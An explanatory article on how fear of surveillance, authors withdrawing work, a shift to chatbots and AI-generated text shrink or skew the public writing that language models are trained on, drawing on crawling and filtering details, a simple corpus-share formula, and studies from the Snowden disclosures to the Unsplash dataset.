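# Chilling effects on public writing and their consequences for AI training data

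## How public writing becomes training data, and where it can be lost

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting it. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of text that now runs to trillions of words. Much of that text comes from pages published on the open web, such as news sites, encyclopedias, blogs and forums. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful expression, or soften it, because they fear consequences. Lawyers and social scientists studied chilling effects long before language models existed, mostly for the harm to speakers and public debate. Chilling effects can now also limit what models learn. If people never publish an opinion, it cannot enter a corpus in their own words, and a model can learn it only from what others write about it.

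Fear is one of several reasons text goes missing from training data. Some writers remove their work to keep it from AI companies, and others now ask chatbots the questions they once asked in public. AI-written pages are also accumulating alongside human ones. These processes act at different stages between a person's opinion and a finished model, so this section describes those stages first.

### From an opinion to a model

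A nurse who thinks her hospital's new staffing rule endangers patients might post about it on a public nursing forum. Before a model can be trained on her post, the post has to stay online, a crawler has to fetch it, and a series of filters has to keep it.

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them. The most important one for language models belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 and that gives away its archive of the web. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, it releases a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages. The same page cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered Common Crawl data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary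 of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list Common Crawl. Both companies also run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot.

The forum's owner can use robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website, to ask crawlers to stay away. The file names crawlers and lists the paths that each may or may not fetch. For example, a line naming GPTBot followed by a line disallowing "/" asks OpenAI's crawler to stay off the whole site. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the standard that defines the file, states that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules and that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Common Crawl states that its crawler obeys the file. OpenAI describes GPTBot as designed to respect it, and Anthropic makes the same commitment for ClaudeBot "where appropriate". A login page is a firmer barrier. Common Crawl holds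 no pages that require a login, so it lacks a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. If the nurse had posted in a members-only group, Common Crawl would not have collected her text.

A crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages, so it may miss a page that is open to it. Common Crawl chooses what to fetch partly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the well-linked middle of the web. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of the pages in a sample. Choosing sites by centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .de) compared with choosing at random. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model each crawl as a partial sample, with a lasting core that every crawl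 captures and a shifting shell around it. In each round, a page in the shell disappears from the web, is fetched, or stays online unfetched until the next round. A post on a small forum is probably in the shell, so if its author deletes it after two months, it may be gone before any crawl fetches it.

Developers then discard most of the archive. Few of them publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The process started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, texts full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty of the original documents. Much of this loss is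 harmless because the same page appears in many crawls, but the language rule removes more than duplicates. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass a comparable English test, so an English-only corpus excludes the other 60%.

The Olmo team trained a small classifier to score how closely each remaining document resembled a set of good examples, which were question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations. The team sorted documents by topic and score, dropped those with low scores and repeated the best up to seven times. It also gave extra weight to science and software, because small test models trained on that mix did better on benchmarks. "Quality" here means predicted usefulness for training, as Ostendorff also stresses, so a complaint about hospital staffing may not score high. How strictly to filter is partly a choice. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data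 Filtering* (2026), a reproduction of one standard set of web filters kept only 13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), but the paper's experiments suggest that models still perform surprisingly well with looser filtering.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text, predicts the next token, and adjusts its internal numbers according to how far off it was, trillions of times. Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl web pages. A single post has almost no effect in a mix this large. The model learns patterns across many posts, such as how often a view appears, who voices it, and which arguments come with it. A shorter phase of 100 billion tokens followed. More than half of those tokens were synthetic, generated by other models mainly to teach mathematics, code and question answering.

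Post-training comes last and shapes how the model answers. Olmo 3's post-training used worked examples to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Some developers also use written principles. Public posts have little direct part in this stage. OpenAI, for instance, reports using tasks it created with experienced professionals and synthetic data from earlier GPT models. Post-training can weaken or strengthen what a model learned from the web, so a view's share of the corpus may differ from its share of the model's answers.

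The nurse cannot find out whether her post became training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, assessed 39 of these summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* and found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls.

### Four ways to lose one post

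**Chilling effect.** The nurse remembers a colleague who lost her job over a similar post. She writes nothing, or she writes that staffing "could be better" and leaves out the danger to patients, so the post she would otherwise have written never exists.

**Withdrawal.** Authors or sites keep text out of AI training by deleting it, locking it, ceasing to publish or blocking crawlers. Here the nurse publishes her post, but the forum's owner, annoyed at AI companies, blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in robots.txt. The nurse may never hear of the decision. The block can affect more than that crawler, since OpenAI says it also takes steps to apply GPTBot signals to the public datasets it uses.

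**Displacement** happens when people write something in private, for convenience, that they would otherwise have written in public. The nurse comes off a night shift, asks a chatbot whether the new ratio is safe, and tells it what she thinks of the rule. She does this because it is quicker, not because she is afraid to post. Her words may still end up in a corpus, because OpenAI may train on conversations unless users opt out and Anthropic does so where users allow it. But only the company that runs the chatbot receives them, not other developers or other nurses.

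The post survives every stage but is **diluted**. Other people publish hundreds of AI-generated articles about hospital staffing, so human text becomes a smaller share of what the crawler collects. The post is as available as before, but it has less weight in the training data.

Parts of this list date from the first months after ChatGPT's release. Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that people might stop contributing to public sites, or withhold their work, while uniform machine-made text accumulated. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) later treated the move from public sites to chatbots, the closing of the open web and the spread of synthetic content as separate questions in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*. None of their five questions is about fear of punishment, though it is the only one of the four processes that doesn't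 require AI.

The distinction matters because these losses have different causes and affect different people. Fear silences people who have something to lose, especially when their opinions could get them into trouble. A crawler block excludes everyone's writing on a site, whatever their views. Displacement removes questions that a chatbot can answer, because people who use chatbots no longer post them. Dilution removes no text, but it most affects views that seldom appear in model output. The remedies also differ. Whistleblower protection will not bring back forum members who have moved to ChatGPT, and a better opt-out signal will not reassure a nurse who is afraid to post.

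The four can look alike from outside. It is a chilling effect if the nurse deletes her post because her manager has found it, and withdrawal if she deletes it because she objects to AI training. Anyone counting posts sees the same gap either way, so a fall in public writing is not by itself evidence of fear. Showing that fear caused it takes some information about motive, or a comparison with people who had no reason to be afraid.

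### How the losses combine

The stages multiply, so a short formula can hold them together. Suppose that people hold several competing views on some question. For view i:

- h_i is the share of people who hold it;
- w_i is the writing rate, the average amount of candid public text that each holder produces;
- a_i is the chance that this text is open to crawlers;
- f_i is the chance that open text passes the filters.

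The view's share of the human text in the corpus, c_i, is then

c_i = (h_i · w_i · a_i · f_i) / Σ_j (h_j · w_j · a_j · f_j)

where the sum runs over all the views. Two refinements fit without trouble. The chance that a crawler actually gets round to an open page can go into a_i. And where developers repeat favoured documents, as the Olmo team did, f_i becomes an average number of copies and may exceed one.

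AI-generated text needs two more quantities. If it makes up a share m of the corpus, and view i has a share g_i within it, the view's share of the whole corpus is

(1 − m) · c_i + m · g_i

Suppose 20% of people hold a view, and fear makes them write half as much about it as everyone else. Access and filtering affect everyone's text equally. The holders contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 units of text and the others 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the view's share of human text is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11.1%. If a quarter of the corpus is AI text, and 5% of that text expresses the view, the view's share of the whole corpus is 0.75 × 11.1% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 9.6%. The table includes two more cases for comparison.

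| Invented case | Amount of human text | View's share of human text | View's share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes freely | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone writes half as much | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Only the holders write half as much | 90 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| The same, with a quarter of the corpus AI text | 90 | 11.1% | 9.6% |

The second row loses half of all human text and the balance of views does not move. The third loses a tenth, and the view's share drops by almost half. This is the main lesson of the formula: a loss that hits all views equally shrinks the corpus without skewing it, and only unequal loss skews it. The algebra is plain once one view's share stands over another's, because the denominators cancel:

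c_i / c_j = (h_i / h_j) · (w_i / w_j) · (a_i / a_j) · (f_i / f_j)

Any factor common to both views drops out. Statisticians describe the unequal case as data "missing not at random": the text is absent for reasons connected with what it would have said, and the text that remains misrepresents the whole. The sheer size of a loss is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Filters that discard almost 99% of documents could in principle leave the balance of opinion untouched, while the silence of a few thousand people could all but erase a view that only they hold. (A smaller corpus has costs of its own, above all for views so rare that they survive in a handful of documents.)

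Moderate losses compound because the terms multiply. If the holders in the example also gather on forums that block crawlers, and their text is therefore half as likely to be open as other people's, their share of human text falls from 11.1% to 5.9%.

The damage from softening is harder to see than the damage from silence. If the holders fill the other half of their writing with the majority's opinion, which social scientists call preference falsification, the view's share is 10% but the total amount of text stays the same, so counting posts would not reveal the change.

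AI text can raise or lower a view's share of the corpus. It lowers the share in the example because the view appears in 5% of AI text, compared with 11.1% of the remaining human text. If the view appeared in 20% of AI text, its share of the corpus would rise to 13.3%.

Outsiders can test f more directly than the other three terms, by running published filters on public pages, and these filters clearly remove some kinds of page more than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on a sample page from each of 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. One widely used set of rules removed 19% of the pages from law sites and 47% of those from women's fashion sites, which multiplies the weight of law relative to fashion by about 1.5. Some of this gap is harmless, because many heavily filtered pages were product listings. The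 same rules differed much less between regions, removing 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia, which changes their relative weight by a factor of about 1.07. Filters that look for a resemblance to Wikipedia and similar sources also tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, according to earlier work that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews.

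Word lists can be even cruder filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, and a second list, of slurs, caught a slightly larger share of the sentences that mention cisgender people. Two students judged a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Both audits sort text by topic, place or identity rather than by opinion, so they show that f differs between groups of people but not how much it differs between views.

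## How fear of surveillance changes what people write

The writing rate, w in the formula, is harder to measure than the effect of a filter, because unwritten posts can't be counted. Researchers instead ask people what they have held back, run experiments, or compare behaviour before and after people learn that someone is watching. Scholars have two main accounts of how fear works, and each suggests different things to look for.

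### Deterrence and conformity

The older account of chilling effects comes from American law. Paul Freund used the phrase "chilling effect" in a law review article in 1951, and the US Supreme Court took up the idea over the next two decades. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, Justice William Brennan considered a rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. He thought even critics who were right might keep quiet, because they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the expense of trying.

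Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this worry into a theory of deterrence. Courts make mistakes and rules are imprecise, so people who believe that their speech is lawful must still consider that a court may disagree. A simple version of the calculation, in notation that is not Schauer's, is that the nurse from the earlier example publishes her post only if

b > q · (d + e · s)

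where b is what the post is worth to her, q is the chance that the hospital takes her to court, d is the cost of defending herself, e is the chance that the court wrongly finds against her, and s is the penalty. Suppose she sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $20,000 to defend. The post then has an expected cost of $400 even if she is certain to win. On this account people with a lot to lose fall silent first, and clearer laws or cheap legal help would bring some of them back.

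*Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) argues that fear of punishment explains too little. Research on crime finds that the threat of punishment usually has only a modest effect on behaviour, and that most people obey the law because they think it legitimate. Penney instead proposes that people who are unsure how to act look at what others do and conform to what they take to be the norm. For example, a nurse reads on a forum that her colleagues think staffing "could be better", and she writes the same. Being watched adds to the pressure, because someone may notice if she breaks the norm and she does not know what the watcher wants. *The Conforming Effect* (Kaminski and Witnov, 2015) had already used social psychology to argue that surveillance does more than silence people.

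Some of the evidence for this account comes from experiments. Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel found that people relied mainly on social norms when the law was ambiguous, and more so as the ambiguity grew. In other experiments that Penney reviews, even a reminder of being watched, such as a picture of eyes, made people behave more conventionally.

Deterrence mainly predicts silence and conformity mainly predicts softened speech, but deterrence can also soften speech. A nurse who calculates her risks can lower them by toning down her post, and Brennan expected frightened critics to make statements that "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) also treats saying less and saying it differently as ordinary results of fearing punishment. Softened speech alone therefore can't show which account is right.

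The accounts differ more clearly over which threats matter. Penney expects an ordinary statute to chill people weakly, surveillance to chill them more, and a threat aimed at one person to chill that person severely. Penney thinks deterrence also plays a role in the last case, because a personal threat can make punishment seem quick and likely.

Conformity can also lead people to write in support of the majority view, as in the earlier example of preference falsification. But it can make writing harsher, too. Penney uses the same theory to explain some online abuse, since people who join a forum where abuse is normal may become more abusive.

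### What people stopped reading after 2013

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program that collected data from nine American internet companies, including Google and Facebook. The surveillance was already under way, but the public learned of it on a known date, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after the disclosure.

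Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism when it monitors social media. They included "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney took the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted an interrupted time series, which draws one straight line through the months before an event and another through the months after it:

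views = β₀ + β₁ · (month) + β₂ · (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ · (months since June 2013)

The number β₂ measures a sudden jump or drop, and β₃ measures a change in the slope. A steady decline that began earlier would show up in β₁ instead.

Views of the 48 articles immediately dropped by 995,085 a month, about a third of the May total, but the trend did not change significantly. The page on Hamas strongly affected these results. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Without that page, the immediate drop was 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092. The immediate drop therefore appears with or without the Hamas page, but the evidence for a lasting decline appears only when Penney excludes it.

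Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June. Subtracting this leaves a drop of roughly 10% for the terrorism articles, a more cautious estimate than the headline figures. Penney also compared the 30 articles that raters judged most sensitive with 25 articles about domestic security, such as the page on the Department of Homeland Security. The sensitive articles immediately lost 26% of their views, while the security articles showed no statistically significant fall.

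The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the method but pointed out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so the move to phones could explain part of the gap between a falling trend for the terrorism articles and a rising one for the site, but it could hardly explain a drop of a quarter in one month. News is another possible confounder. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 probably sent readers to articles about terrorism, which would have made traffic unusually high in the weeks before the disclosures and the fall afterwards look larger.

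It is also less certain that fear was the reason. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they were to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as noteworthy, and it was higher than the other ratings, but it is below the middle of the scale. This average doesn't rule out fear, though, because a minority of worried readers could produce a fall of 10%.

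Searches for sensitive terms also fell, but by less. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. A later version, which covered 41 countries, found that searches fell by about 4% for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government. Tucker told Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that there were many reasons to expect no effect, including lack of interest in the news.

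Reports soon exaggerated the finding. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The post described the change in the first version as small but definite, and present only in the United States. Google Trends reports each term as a share of all searches, so a term's score can fall when people search more for other things.

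These effects may not last. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour right after the disclosures but the change "faded quickly". His data ended in January 2014 and covered a different service, so it does not directly contradict the Wikipedia result. Both studies provide much stronger evidence of an immediate reaction than of a permanent one.

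All three studies observed real behaviour on a large scale, which makes them the firmest evidence from this period. But they measured reading and searching, and the declines they found did not themselves remove any text from the web. People who stop reading about a subject may write less about it later. Writing may well be more sensitive to surveillance than reading or searching, because a public post exposes its author more than a search does, but page views can't show whether it is.

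### From reading to writing

The evidence on writing is closer to the question but weaker, because most of it is based on what people say they do or would do. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment on willingness to speak. Motherboard describes the sample as 255 people chosen to resemble the US population. Some first saw terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored. All then saw a fictional Facebook post about the US decision to continue airstrikes against the Islamic State and answered questions about their own opinion and whether they would express it.

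The experiment tested an older idea called the spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, making their view look rarer than it is and giving others more reason to keep quiet. Stoycheff divided participants by their attitude to surveillance. Those who supported it became more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing when they thought most people did not. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Together these two groups made up most of the sample.

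Fisher (2016) pointed out that the people in the study who said they had "nothing to hide" held back their minority opinions the most. Deterrence doesn't explain this well, since those people should have the least fear of punishment. Conformity is a better explanation, because people who accept surveillance may also care more about staying close to what they see as the mainstream.

In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who became more willing to speak already thought that they were in the majority. This partly answers the common objection that threats sometimes make people speak more. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of people hold a minority view, and surveillance makes them write 10% less about it while everyone else writes 10% more. The total amount of text rises by 6%, but the minority's share falls from 20% to 17%. The web could therefore gain text and become less balanced. The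 experiment can't supply the real numbers, because it covered one subject and measured willingness to speak, not how much people wrote.

In surveys, people reported what they had actually done, though the results depended on their memory and honesty. Strategic Study India (2016) reported a 2015 Pew survey in which 87% of American adults had heard of the Snowden stories. About a third of those people said they had changed their phone or internet habits as a result, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms online. PEN America, an association of writers, also surveyed writers, and its *Speech in the Machine* (2023) cites that survey by its title, *Chilling Effects: NSA Surveillance Drives U.S. Writers to Self-Censor*. Writers matter disproportionately because they publish so much. But PEN campaigns for free expression, and writers who worry about surveillance may have been more likely to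 respond.

People gave similar answers about surveillance by companies. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had taken data from the Facebook profiles of more than 87 million people. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025), the introduction to a book on chilling effects, describes a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users a few months later. A quarter said they now censored their Facebook posts, 19% said they posted less, and 10% had deleted or deactivated their accounts. On other social media, 20% were more careful about what they posted and 4% had closed an account. Many more people became careful than left, so a count of closed accounts would have missed most of the change.

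Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, recalls a study whose participants knew that researchers were monitoring their social media use. Some of them posted less often, showed less emotion and tried to use more "appropriate" language. Saha gives no figures, and people who agree to take part in a study are in a different position from people who fear the police. Even so, a corpus built from those accounts would have contained less text, and calmer text, than the same people normally wrote.

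Not every experiment has found a chilling effect. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013) tested whether the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform, and found little sign that it did. They concluded that privacy scholars had overstated the danger. But they warned that participants had chosen whether to accept the exposure, so those who accepted may already have been inclined to follow social norms. Embarrassment is also a milder threat than losing a job or a visa. The result is a good reason not to assume that all kinds of surveillance have the same effect.

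### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the secret surveillance of almost everyone that Snowden revealed, some newer monitoring is public, and its targets know who they are. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a policy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes several programs. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the social media of student visa holders. That year Immigration and Customs Enforcement also invited bids for software to analyse "behavioral and social media sentiment". Software can score the opinions of a whole population, which is far more than analysts could read. The group wants Congress to prohibit police agencies that receive federal money from using software this way.

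The threat to foreign students is close to the kind Penney expects to be most powerful, because it is aimed at them personally and the penalty could be having to leave the country. Penney's 2025 book opens with the case of a permanent resident of the United States whom federal authorities detained for taking part in campus protests. Checks on an account also cover existing posts, so students have a reason to delete those as well as to stop writing new ones. If they do, a later crawl would find less of their writing than an earlier one.

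The monitoring is better documented than its effect on what people write. Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its discussion of that effect on general research about surveillance and gives no figures for what students or visa applicants have stopped writing. A study like Penney's could compare public posts by foreign students with those by American students at the same universities, before and after the State Department's announcement in March 2025. If only the foreign students wrote less about politics afterward, fear would be a much better explanation than a general loss of interest in social media.

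Legal scholars are still debating the theory too. In 2026, after a symposium in February, the *Virginia Journal of Law & Technology* devoted a special issue to Penney's book. Its articles cover topics from content moderation to whether chilled speakers can bring a case in court. One, by J. Nathan Matias and Lucas Wright, uses research on AI bias to discuss opportunities for testing the conformity theory empirically. Penney's contribution is titled *When the Chilling Effects Are the Point*, and the book similarly argues that some governments now create fear deliberately to silence people. In that case, clearer rules might not get people to speak again, because officials may prefer to keep the rules vague.

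Cautious writers used to be able to avoid some of this risk by using pseudonyms. The nurse could post under an invented name and say exactly what she thought. Language models can help link such accounts to real people, for instance by comparing the style and small personal details of a pseudonymous post with text published under a real name. This raises q, the chance in the deterrence formula that someone pursues her. If pseudonymous writers are more candid than others, deterring them would matter a lot for training data, since their posts may be the only public record of what they think.

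Whether this has changed how people write depends partly on publicity, because people can only fear a capability they have heard of. The NSA was collecting data long before June 2013, but the drop that Penney measured came after the news. Pseudonymous writing may also change little until a well-publicised unmasking, and then change suddenly. A reasonable test would be to count posts from new or throwaway accounts before and after such an unmasking. Penney told an interviewer that people fear a digital profile that follows them forever, according to a summary in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), but this is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement.

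### Why a fall in posting proves little

Incogni surveyed 1,000 American adults in June 2026, and 55% said they posted less on social media than five years earlier, according to Social Media Today. Incogni sells a service that removes personal data from the internet, so it has a commercial interest in public worry about exposure. Respondents also gave reasons that have little to do with surveillance. More than half said that keeping up a social media presence "feels like work", and some cited political division. Some of the missing posts have probably moved to private message groups, often for reasons other than fear.

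RTÉ's *Why have so many people stopped posting on social media?* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* analysis of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries, in which daily time on social platforms fell by almost 10% between 2022 and the end of 2024. Use was still rising in North America, yet more than half of Incogni's American respondents said they were posting less. Time spent on social media is therefore a poor guide to how much people write there.

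Constance de Saint Laurent, a psychologist at Maynooth University, told RTÉ that posting began to fall six or seven years ago, when people realised that what they said online mattered and became more careful. Platforms then filled the gap with advertisements and posts from strangers, which gave people even less reason to contribute. The initial caution was mostly about sharing private life. A user who stops posting holiday photographs reduces the amount of public text but does not change the balance of political opinion in it.

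Such surveys also don't measure how much text a corpus has lost, because they count people. A 2019 Pew study found that 10% of Twitter's users wrote about 80% of all tweets. The loss of text could therefore be small if the 55% are mostly people who seldom posted anyway, or very large if they include many of the heaviest writers, and the survey doesn't show which is true.

### Who falls silent

Fear of surveillance skews a corpus only if it reduces some people's writing more than others'. Deterrence should most affect people with a lot to lose. For example, a foreign student who publishes an opinion about a war risks losing a visa, while an American student with the same opinion does not. Conformity should most affect people who think their opinion is unusual, whether or not it is. Stoycheff's experiment directly supports the prediction about conformity, but only for how willing people said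 they were to speak.

*Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, argues that theories of social influence often treat everyone as alike, even though some people are less able than others to protect themselves by blending in. A nurse can rewrite her post until it sounds like her colleagues' posts. But someone who attracts hostility because of race or religion may attract it whatever the post says, which leaves silence or open defiance. The reply also raises the question of resistance among vulnerable groups, some of whose members respond to pressure by speaking out. Pressure could therefore increase or reduce a group's writing overall, so researchers have to measure the effect rather than assume it.

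Harassment adds to the inequality. Penney reports that women and racial and sexual minorities are disproportionately the victims of online threats and stalking. His book describes the novelist Stephanie Feldman, whom an impersonator on Twitter portrayed as a supporter of killing white men. Feldman received threats every day for months, began to censor her books and online messages, and eventually left social media altogether. She was even afraid to go online to promote a book she had edited. The public web lost a professional writer's work without any government involvement.

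A forum can lose a group of people and still keep many of their views, because others share them. If harassment drives women off a forum, it loses what they would have said on every subject, but on many of those subjects they agree with the men who stay. The balance of opinion shifts most on subjects where a group's experience gives it a distinctive view, such as what it is like to receive threats. Foreign students' views on immigration enforcement are probably another example.

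The direction of the skew can also change depending on who holds power. In 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. By 2025 the State Department was examining foreign students. A corpus that spans both periods may have lost some text from each side, and the losses could partly cancel in a simple count of left and right. But the corpus would still be missing criticism of the government in power at the time, which both groups had reason to hold back.

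The number of people who stop writing may be small. A few people often write most of what is online about a particular hospital, employer or detention centre, and they are usually easy to identify. If three nurses had written nearly everything critical about one hospital and two of them stopped, the change would not show up in a national survey, but most of the criticism a future model could have learned from would be gone.

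## How writers and artists react when their work trains AI

Some people who face no threat still withhold their work because they object to AI companies training on it or see no reason to supply it for free. This withdrawal can be easier to study than silence caused by fear, because a training dataset sometimes has a public release date and known contents. The best evidence comes from photographers rather than writers.

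### The Unsplash experiment

Unsplash is a stock photography site where contributors give away pictures for anyone to use. In the summer of 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert, Alexander Staub and three colleagues, compares contributors who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not, before and after the release.

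The dataset had a nature theme, so the selection was not random. A landscape photographer was more likely to have a picture in it than someone who photographed offices, and the two might have behaved differently anyway. The study therefore compares changes rather than levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among contributors in the dataset) − (change among the others)

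In an invented example, both groups upload ten pictures a month before the release. Afterwards, the contributors in the dataset average 5.4 and the others average nine. The method attributes the fall from ten to nine to whatever affected everyone, such as the pandemic. The remaining gap of 3.6 pictures is the estimated effect of the release, or 40% of the nine pictures otherwise expected. This assumes that the groups would have moved together if Unsplash had released nothing. Nobody can test that directly, but the two groups behaved similarly before the release, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the Spanish business school where Staub works.

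The real effect was about as large as in the example. In the 2024 version, contributors in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less a month. A 2025 revision, retitled *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, reports a drop in uploads of about 38%. That average counts months without uploads as zero, so it includes both people who slowed down and people who stopped. Accounts in the affected group were only about one percentage point less likely to remain on the site, so most of the drop must have come from people who kept their accounts.

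Professionals, successful photographers and people with more pictures in the dataset reacted most strongly. The fall also grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available and received a lot of publicity. Affected photographers were three times as likely as others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its pictures. Some of the work missing from the free site may have moved there, where it would be unavailable as training data but still available to paying customers.

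New pictures on Unsplash also became less diverse, though estimates of the decline have changed. The 2024 version reported that uploads became about 5% less varied and 30% less novel. Newer figures from Esade show that variety fell by around 4% and repetition rose by 2.5% over three years. These results may not conflict, since novelty and repetition may not be exact opposites, but the newer figures suggest a much milder change than the 30% drop in novelty.

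Most of this change came from which photographers left or stopped contributing, rather than from photographers choosing new subjects. If the only active contributor who photographs glaciers stops, the new pictures on the site become less varied even if everyone else carries on as before. The range of topics on a forum can narrow in the same way when members leave.

Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, and Peukert and colleagues found no significant change in their uploads there. Those uploads should have risen if the photographers had moved their pictures to Instagram, and fallen if they had lost interest in photography or had less time for it. The result suggests that they were reacting to something about Unsplash. However, the comparison covers only one other platform, and some pictures may have gone to personal websites or paying clients.

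Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons, but the move to Unsplash+ and the stronger reaction among people with more pictures in the dataset both suggest that AI training was the cause. Contributors outside the dataset, who formed the comparison group, may also have heard about the release and cut back in case their own pictures were used next. If so, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

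### How far the result applies to text

The 40% figure cannot be assumed to apply to writing. Writers seldom learn that a particular dataset contains their work, because developers rarely say which sites they use. Most know only that AI companies train on the web in general. They all learn this at about the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with.

A professional photographer uses Unsplash to attract attention and clients, and AI images threaten both. People also publish text for other reasons. The nurse in the earlier example posts to warn her colleagues, and her warning is just as useful to them if a model later learns from it. Professionals reacted most on Unsplash, so the result probably applies better to freelance journalists, novelists and bloggers with a following than to ordinary forum members.

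Nature photographs also seldom express opinions, so a 4% fall in visual variety is weak evidence about the balance of views in a corpus. That balance shifts only if people with some views withdraw more than others, which probably happens on at least one subject. Suppose 30% of those who write about technology distrust AI companies, and they cut their public writing by 40% while everyone else writes as much as before. Their share of the text would fall from 30% to about 20%. Future models would then learn about AI companies from a friendlier set of writers, even though nobody had tried to suppress criticism.

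### What writers say about training

Many writers object. The Authors Guild, an American professional body, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023 and reported nearly universal opposition to training without permission. Interviews have found more mixed views. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 33 writers in the United States and Canada. The researchers recruited novelists, poets, journalists and fan fiction authors, and deliberately included both people who used AI in their writing and people who avoided it, so the interviews show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

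The writers were more worried about the power of technology companies than about the technology. They expected other people to read, imitate and build on their work, and several extended that expectation to models. Six were ambivalent or positive about training because they believed in making information free. But many saw commercial training without consent as a lack of respect for their labour. Those who earned most of their income from creative writing were the most likely to want payment. Many distinguished between rich companies and nonprofit projects. Several would gladly have contributed to a model that taught people to read, for example, but saw no way to stop anyone using the same model for something else.

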